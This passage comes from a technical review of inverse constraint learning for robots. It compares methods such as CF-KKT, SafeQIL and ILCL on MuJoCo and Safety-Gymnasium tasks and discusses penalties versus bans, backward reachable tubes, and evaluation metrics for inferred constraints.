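The improvement is smallest on HalfCheetah, the only task here that keeps a constraint from the 2022 benchmark, and that difference is uncertain because the spreads are 59 and 49 steps. CF-KKT earned more reward than ICSDICE on BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper, and less on the other three tasks.

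CF-KKT depends on knowing how the reward changes with each state and action. Replacing the true reward on HalfCheetah with a network trained to predict its values raised violations from 54 to 134 steps. Training the network to match the reward's gradients as well reduced them to 51. A learned reward that predicts values well can therefore still be too inaccurate for inferring a constraint.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran part of CF-KKT on the original Blocked Half-Cheetah task. It had a lower violation rate and a higher feasible reward than BC2L and MECL, and did about as well as GACL. GACL and VICRL already had no violations on this task in 2022, so the task can no longer show much progress in safety.

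### Human demonstrations in Safety-Gymnasium

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) used harder tasks and human demonstrators. For each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, people steered the robot by keyboard through 40 episodes without incurring any cost. The learning algorithms received the reward but not the cost.

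The SafeQIL method estimates how closely a state resembles the demonstrated ones, rather than producing an explicit constraint. In unfamiliar states, it replaces the task reward with a penalty and keeps the predicted future reward below that of a similar demonstrated state. This discourages the agent from leaving familiar states for a large reward and encourages it to return if it does.

The table shows the average reward per episode over three seeds, with the cost in brackets.

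| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrators | 11.4 (0) | 24.3 (0) | 14.1 (0) | 7.5 (0) |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 (34) | 27.1 (29) | −3.8 (70) | −0.6 (57) |
| VICRL | 21.9 (63) | 26.3 (5) | −14.1 (35) | −9.1 (56) |
| GAIL with SAC | 7.2 (45) | 11.9 (34) | 0.1 (98) | 0.8 (88) |
| SAC, ignoring cost | 27.5 (49) | 58.8 (392) | 19.5 (299) | 1.5 (245) |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than unconstrained SAC on all four tasks, but its cost always exceeded the usual threshold of 25, and its reward was negative on Button and Push. The humans completed all four tasks without any cost. VICRL met the threshold only on Circle, where the constraint is a simple boundary, as in the 2022 benchmark. On Goal, which scatters hazards across the floor, VICRL had a higher cost than unconstrained SAC. The method of Malik and colleagues never met the threshold with either of the two groups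 of settings the researchers used.

Push is a poor test of constraint inference because the algorithms did poorly at the task itself. Even without any constraint, SAC earned only 1.5 there, compared with 7.5 for the humans. The comparison may also favour SafeQIL a little, because Papadopoulos and Vouros searched for the older methods' main settings only on Goal and then adjusted one coefficient per task. With three seeds, some results are very uncertain, such as SafeQIL's cost of 70 on Button, which has a spread of 73.

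### A common benchmark has not taken hold

Later researchers have reused the 2022 benchmark's tasks, data and code, but it has not become the standard test.

| Work | Tasks | Safety score | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Lap track, HalfCheetah, Ant | Violations per step | Reward until first violation |
| Liu and colleagues | Five MuJoCo and two highway tasks | Share of episodes with a violation | Reward until first violation |
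| Hugessen and colleagues | The same five MuJoCo tasks | Share of episodes with a violation | Reward until first violation |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros | Four Safety-Gymnasium tasks | Cost per episode | Full return |
| Zhang and colleagues, main robot tests | Five MuJoCo tasks from ICSDICE | Violating steps per episode | Full return |

These scores are not interchangeable, because only some of them count how long a violation lasts or include the reward collected during it.

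Task names are also inconsistent. "BlockedAnt" refers to a position limit in the 2022 benchmark and a joint-speed limit in the ICSDICE tasks. Zhang and colleagues use the name for both, in different experiments.

Part of the reason is that researchers have moved on to other kinds of constraint. *Learning soft constraints from constrained expert demonstrations* infers limits that the expert satisfies only on average, and tests its method on its own synthetic, robot and highway tasks. *ILCL* (2025) infers rules about the order of events, which no constraint on single states can express. It uses three tasks of its own and also tests the learned rules in newly generated environments. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on a version of the problem in which several tasks with different rewards share one constraint.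 A position limit on HalfCheetah would not test what is new in any of these methods.

Few of the robot experiments measure the inferred constraint itself. Zhang and colleagues did so with demonstrations from the 2022 benchmark, where the true limit for both Half-Cheetah and Ant is −3. They specified in advance that the constraint was a minimum position, so the learner had to infer only its value.

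| Method | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Their method for constraints of known form | −2.98 | −2.05 |
| ICSDICE, given the same form | −1.23 | −3.99 |

On Half-Cheetah, ICSDICE placed the limit 1.77 units too far forward, banning a safe stretch of track. A policy that obeyed this limit would never break the true constraint, so its violation rate would be 0%.

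## Does obeying the constraint show that it was inferred correctly?

A policy can have a violation rate of zero even if the learner banned too much or replaced the constraint with a penalty just large enough to prevent violations in the test. These mistakes stay hidden as long as the robot, the scene and the reward are the same as in the demonstrations, and most benchmarks never change any of them.

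### A ban or a large enough penalty

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step on its way to a goal, and the shortest route crosses a zone. The demonstrator goes around the zone, which adds 2 steps. A learner can explain this with a ban on the zone or with a penalty for entering it. Any penalty above 2 makes the detour the better choice, so the demonstrations set a lower limit on the penalty but no upper limit.

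Now suppose someone builds a wall that makes the detour longer.

| What the learner inferred | Detour adds 2 steps | Detour adds 12 steps | Detour adds 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 | Goes around | Crosses the zone | Crosses the zone |
| Penalty of 20 | Goes around | Goes around | Crosses the zone |
| Ban | Goes around | Goes around | Goes around |

In the original scene, all three learners have the same return and no violations, and more demonstrations from that scene would not distinguish them. If a demonstrator accepts a 12-step detour in another scene, the penalty must be at least 12. Crossing the zone to avoid a 30-step detour would rule out a ban. But no number of detours can prove a ban, because a finite penalty larger than the longest detour would explain them equally well.

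### When the two forms are equivalent

A Lagrangian method maximises $r-\lambda c$, so the multiplier $\lambda$ turns the cost into a penalty. Yue and colleagues state that, when the cost is known, the best multiplier gives this problem the same optimal value as the constrained one if the reward and cost are bounded and at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the threshold. A hard constraint fails the second condition because its threshold is zero and no policy can have a negative cost. In problems with finitely many states and actions, such as the example above, a large enough multiplier still makes the two optimal values equal.

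Hugessen and colleagues prove that a learner that infers the cost can drop the multiplier if, for every cost function it can choose, it can also choose any positive multiple of that function. A network with outputs between 0 and 1 does not meet this condition, because it cannot represent costs above 1.

Neither result shows that the same penalty will work in a new task, because the right multiplier depends on the reward and the scene. Suppose the learner gave the zone a cost of 3 before the wall made the detour 12 steps longer. If a user keeps this cost as a fixed penalty, the robot crosses the zone. If the user instead treats it as the cost in a CMDP with a threshold of zero, the algorithm raises a new multiplier until $3\lambda>12$, and the robot goes around. Hugessen and colleagues recommend the second approach and argue that their simpler method therefore transfers just as well. But the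 user has to decide that the cost represents a hard constraint, because the demonstrations don't show whether it does.

Yue and colleagues prove that a change in the reward or the dynamics can cancel the effect of the fixed penalty if a user keeps it. They also prove that a transferred cost keeps the policy safe wherever the critical regions of the old and new environments overlap.

Learning the fixed penalty takes fewer samples than inferring a cost. Yue and colleagues' upper bounds on the number of samples differ by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. These are worst-case bounds for finite problems, so the difference in practice may be much smaller. Inferring a cost takes more data because the learner has to estimate whether each action the expert avoids would have earned more reward than the expert's own choice.

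### What the success of ordinary reward inference shows

On the five MuJoCo tasks in the 2022 benchmark, ordinary reward inference did at least as well as MECL, the standard constraint method. With five seeds per task, both the plain and improved versions of reward inference had significantly lower violation rates than MECL on three of four summary statistics, and the improved version earned significantly more feasible reward on all four.

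The new method also needed little tuning. Hugessen and colleagues tried two values of one learning rate per task, while the older methods use many settings chosen separately for each environment.

Since the new method trains its policies with SAC and MECL uses PPO, the researchers also tried to build a version of MECL that uses SAC. None of the six combinations of learning rates they tested worked consistently across the tasks. This could mean that the multiplier makes training harder, or just that their version needed other adjustments.

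The results show that a learner can produce a policy that obeys the constraint without using a constrained algorithm. However, the experiments test every policy in the environment that produced the demonstrations and with the same reward, where a large enough penalty has the same effect as a ban. They therefore do not establish that penalties and constraints are interchangeable, since explicit constraints might transfer better to a different environment or reward.

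### The learned set depends on the robot

A learner that correctly infers a ban may still ban more than the demonstrator had in mind. A car moving at 10 m/s toward a wall 5 m away has not hit anything yet, but it may be unable to stop in time. A careful driver never gets into this situation, so the demonstrations never include it, and the learner bans it along with the collision.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which the robot has already broken the constraint, for example by touching the wall. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and every state from which the robot cannot avoid failure if disturbances such as wind act in the worst possible way.

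They first prove that demonstrations cannot distinguish a demonstrator who avoids the failure set from one who avoids the whole tube. A policy that never fails must stay out of the tube, because entering it leads to failure, and any policy that stays out of the tube never fails, because the tube includes the failure set. The best policies are therefore the same under either constraint.

They then prove that an ideal learner recovers the tube. The learner first trains a policy without any constraint, with enough randomness that it visits every state. It then trains a classifier to separate this policy's states from the expert's. If $\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)$ and $\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)$ are how often each of them visits a state, the best classifier gives the state a score of

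$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)} .$$

The expert never enters the tube, so the score is infinite there. The proof assumes that the expert occasionally visits every state outside the tube. Real experts skip safe states that they have no reason to visit, so the learner may ban those states too.

#### Strong and weak brakes

The tube depends on what the robot can do. From 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs $10^2/(2\times5)=10$ m to stop, and one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m. If the demonstrators drove the car with strong brakes, the learned set at that speed starts 10 m before the wall. At 15 m from the wall, the car with weak brakes is outside the learned set, although it can no longer avoid the crash.

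The outcome depends on how the second car uses the set. A safety filter that checks only the current state would let the car keep driving 15 m from the wall. A planner that must keep the whole future path out of the set would start braking 20 m from the wall, because braking later would take the car into the set. A policy trained from scratch on the weaker car, with the learned set as its constraint, would learn to do the same.

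Transfer in the other direction makes the car too cautious. If the set is learned on the car with weak brakes, the car with strong brakes has to stay 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, although 10 m would be enough. In some environments, a set learned on a less agile robot may leave a more agile one without a permitted route.

Qadri and colleagues write that transfer from a moderately agile robot to a less agile one also causes excess caution. In the braking example it does not, because the weaker brakes fail in every state where the stronger ones fail.

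#### The experiments

Qadri and colleagues tested how well the tube could be recovered using a simulated car, described by its position and heading, that had to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. They built an agile version, whose speed and turning commands ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, and a less agile one, whose commands ranged from −0.7 to 0.7. PPO experts given the obstacle's location generated about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They also computed the true tube for each version on a grid of 8 million points.

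The true tube was larger for the less agile car, and the learned sets were similar in shape to the true tubes. The remaining errors were partly due to having few demonstrations in some places. The experiment supports the theory for a simple system with three state variables. The conclusions about transfer come from mathematical arguments, since the researchers did not train a policy for one car using the set learned from the other.

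Qadri and colleagues note that earlier experiments often used agile robots, for which the tube is almost the same as the failure set. This may have led researchers to think that their methods recover the true constraint. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one set of banned states for each of several robots and keeping only the states common to all the sets. For the two cars, this leaves the 10 m zone at 10 m/s. The zone would shrink to the wall itself only if the demonstrations also came from a car that could stop almost instantly.

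### When the demonstrator's reward is unknown

Most constraint inference methods follow Scobee and Sastry in assuming that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues explain in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a demonstrator may avoid a state either because it is forbidden or because it offers little reward, and that only a learner that knows the reward can tell which.

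A wrong assumption about the reward can create a false constraint. Suppose a demonstrator dislikes gravel about as much as three extra steps and takes a two-step detour around it. A learner that assumes the demonstrator cares only about the number of steps will infer that gravel is forbidden.

Inferring the reward as well makes the problem harder. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if the learner can choose any reward function, the inferred reward does not generally carry over to slightly different dynamics and arbitrary constraint thresholds. Only the true reward, up to an added constant, works in all the cases the proof considers. The paper avoids the problem by restricting which rewards the learner can choose.

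#### Several demonstrators with different goals

Demonstrators with different preferences can help, because a place that all of them avoid is more likely to be forbidden. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, from May 2026, applies this idea in its method, MOCI. In the test with the grass and rock experts, who must both avoid water, MOCI received 10 unlabeled paths from each.

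MOCI repeats three steps:

1. It estimates the probability that each path came from each type of expert.
2. It adjusts the estimated preferences of each type to fit the paths assigned to it.
3. It bans the unvisited tiles that best explain all the paths, one at a time, as the algorithm of Scobee and Sastry does.

In a separate test with 50 random sets of demonstrations, the researchers compared this version with one that assumed all the paths came from a single type of expert. Precision is the share of tiles banned by the method that were truly forbidden, and recall is the share of forbidden tiles that the method banned.

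| Assumed types of expert | Precision | Recall | Free tiles wrongly banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.857 | 0.935 | 2.2% |
| Two | 0.869 | 0.955 | 2.1% |

The differences are small compared with the spread between runs, which was about 0.16 for precision with two types. Modelling the experts separately therefore mattered little for finding the water, although it explained the paths slightly better. MOCI also requires the number of expert types in advance.

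The experiment does not fully separate rewards from constraints. Both experts have two reasons to avoid water, because their true preferences make it unattractive and it is also forbidden. If MOCI failed to ban a water tile, the learned preferences might still keep the robot away, and counting only violations would then not reveal the mistake. The grid also has only 36 tiles, so the results provide little evidence about robots that move continuously.

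#### Staying within what demonstrators have done

Another approach does not infer the reward. Qadri and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Lindner and others that restricts a new policy to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. It assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as speed or time spent near people.

Suppose two safe demonstrators have average costs of 10 and 20, and the threshold is 25. Any mixture of their behaviour has an average cost between 10 and 20, so it is safe even if the learner knows neither the weights nor the threshold. But the method also rejects safe behaviour that no mixture of the demonstrations can match. Baert and colleagues object that such methods can fit the demonstrations too closely.

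### Moving the constraint to new scenes

*ILCL* tests transfer more directly than most work on constraint inference. After inferring a rule about the order of events, the method uses that rule to train a new policy in a changed environment. For navigation, the researchers used 20 demonstrations and tested in a workspace 1.5 times as large, with different numbers, sizes and positions of coloured regions. For peg insertion, the holes were tilted by up to 10° in the demonstrations and by 45° or 90° in either direction in the tests.

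Policies from the five comparison methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of test episodes, except for one method on a surface-wiping task, where the robot often got stuck at the start. These failures are weak evidence about transfer in general, because several of the methods can only express constraints on single states and actions, and the policies often broke the rules in the training scenes too.

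ILCL did better, but its policies still broke the true rule in 63.3% of episodes on the peg task. The researchers attribute this partly to the policy training, which softens the constraint in favour of reward, and partly to a measure that counts even a tiny, momentary mistake as a violation.

They checked the first explanation using one learned rule per task. They collected 1,000 paths that satisfied the learned rule and counted how many broke the true rule. This excludes violations caused by a policy that did not follow the learned rule.

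| Task | What the true rule requires | Paths that obey the learned rule but break the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
| Wiping | Press on the surface only between two marked points | 0% |
| Peg insertion | Keep the required contacts while tilting and inserting the peg | 11.2% |

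If the peg example is typical, most of the violations came from policy training rather than from a wrongly inferred constraint, so the violation rate alone would have made the inference look much worse than it was.

The researchers also used a learned rule on a real Franka arm with holes tilted by 90°, 60° and −25°. The arm inserted the peg each time after up to four hours of training per hole. This shows that the rule can be useful on real hardware, but three demonstrations without a measured violation rate are too little evidence to judge its reliability.

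Baert and colleagues instead test whether a learned cost also works for agents with other rewards. This test is closer to the penalty example because an agent with a new reward may gain more by breaking the constraint.

### Comparing the learned set with the true one

In a simulator, researchers can compare the inferred constraint with the true one without training a policy. A common measure is the overlap, the shared area as a fraction of the combined area. It does not show whether the learned set is too large or too small. Suppose 10 tiles are truly forbidden:

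| Learned set | Overlap | Precision | Recall | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 forbidden tiles and 10 free ones | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Unnecessary detours |
| Only 5 of the forbidden tiles | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Violations |

The MOCI evaluation has the advantage of using precision and recall, which distinguish these cases. It also measures the mean squared error between the true and inferred constraints on a 25-tile grid, which was 0.027 for MOCI and 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. If every tile is marked either free or forbidden, an error of 0.25 means about six wrong tiles, and 0.027 means less than one.

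Zhang and colleagues measured overlap in their October 2026 work on learning constraints without unsafe data. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 across the four maze floor plans, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE. This result is stronger evidence of successful inference than a low violation rate, but two of the researchers' choices limit what it shows.

First, the methods produce scores on different scales, so Zhang and colleagues marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as unsafe for every method. This makes the comparison fair but does not test whether a method can find the right boundary itself. If the true unsafe zone covered 10% of the floor, even a method that ranked every position correctly would have an overlap of 10/15, or 0.67.

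Second, they evaluated the learned constraint only for a robot at rest. A robot at rest outside the zone can stay there, so the tube and the failure set are the same at zero speed. The test therefore does not penalise a method for recovering the tube, but it also does not check what the learned constraint forbids at high speed.

A larger overlap does not always mean fewer violations. With CF-KKT's maps, the robot spent 4.2% of its steps in the true zone on the Obstacle floor plan, where the overlap was 0.590, and 8.0% on Disk, where the overlap was 0.815. An error on a side of the zone that the robot never approaches has little effect, while a small gap at a corner on its route can cause a violation in every episode. Both measures are useful because overlap describes the whole map and the violation rate describes the part that one planner used.

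If researchers know the form of the constraint, they can compare the inferred value with the true one, as Zhang and colleagues did for Half-Cheetah and Ant. From a single demonstration per task, the same method inferred a limit of 0.048 for Swimmer, where the true value was 0.04, and found the true value of 64 for a quadcopter. Its error on Ant may have been larger because the demonstrations were further from optimal. The rules ILCL learns can be checked in the same way. In one navigation example, the learned rule was to stay 0.205 away from red regions, and the true distance was 0.2.

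Checking an inferred constraint directly requires choosing whether to compare it with the failure set or the tube. For the car with strong brakes, a learner that recovers the tube perfectly would forbid driving at 10 m/s within 10 m of the wall. This constraint would match the tube exactly but count as a large error against the failure set. Researchers can compute both sets for a small system, as Qadri and colleagues did, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows.

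### When a local constraint is enough

Many users do not need a constraint that works everywhere. Hugessen and colleagues give the example of a power network whose human operators follow safety rules that nobody has fully written down. The aim is to replace the operators' control policy with one that performs better on the same network. If the equipment and the reward stay the same, a penalty that keeps the new policy within those rules may be enough.

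A constraint that depends on the robot can even be more useful than the true one. A filter that uses the tube can intervene while the crash is still avoidable, whereas one that checks only whether the car is touching the wall would act too late. Knowing the tube also makes training easier, because the learner can discard a path once failure is inevitable, without waiting for it to happen. For the robot that supplied the demonstrations, the learned set removes the need to compute the tube, which is difficult for complex systems.

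An inferred constraint that bans too much is often acceptable as well. A robot that avoids a few free tiles loses some reward but hurts nobody, as long as it can still reach its goal. For a user who only needs safe behaviour in one place, a low violation rate and an acceptable return are reasonable measures of success.

This argument is weaker for a fixed penalty, even if the environment never changes. The learner sets the penalty high enough to stop the shortcuts that its own training algorithm finds. If a better algorithm later finds a shortcut through the zone that saves 12 steps, a penalty of 3 will not stop it.
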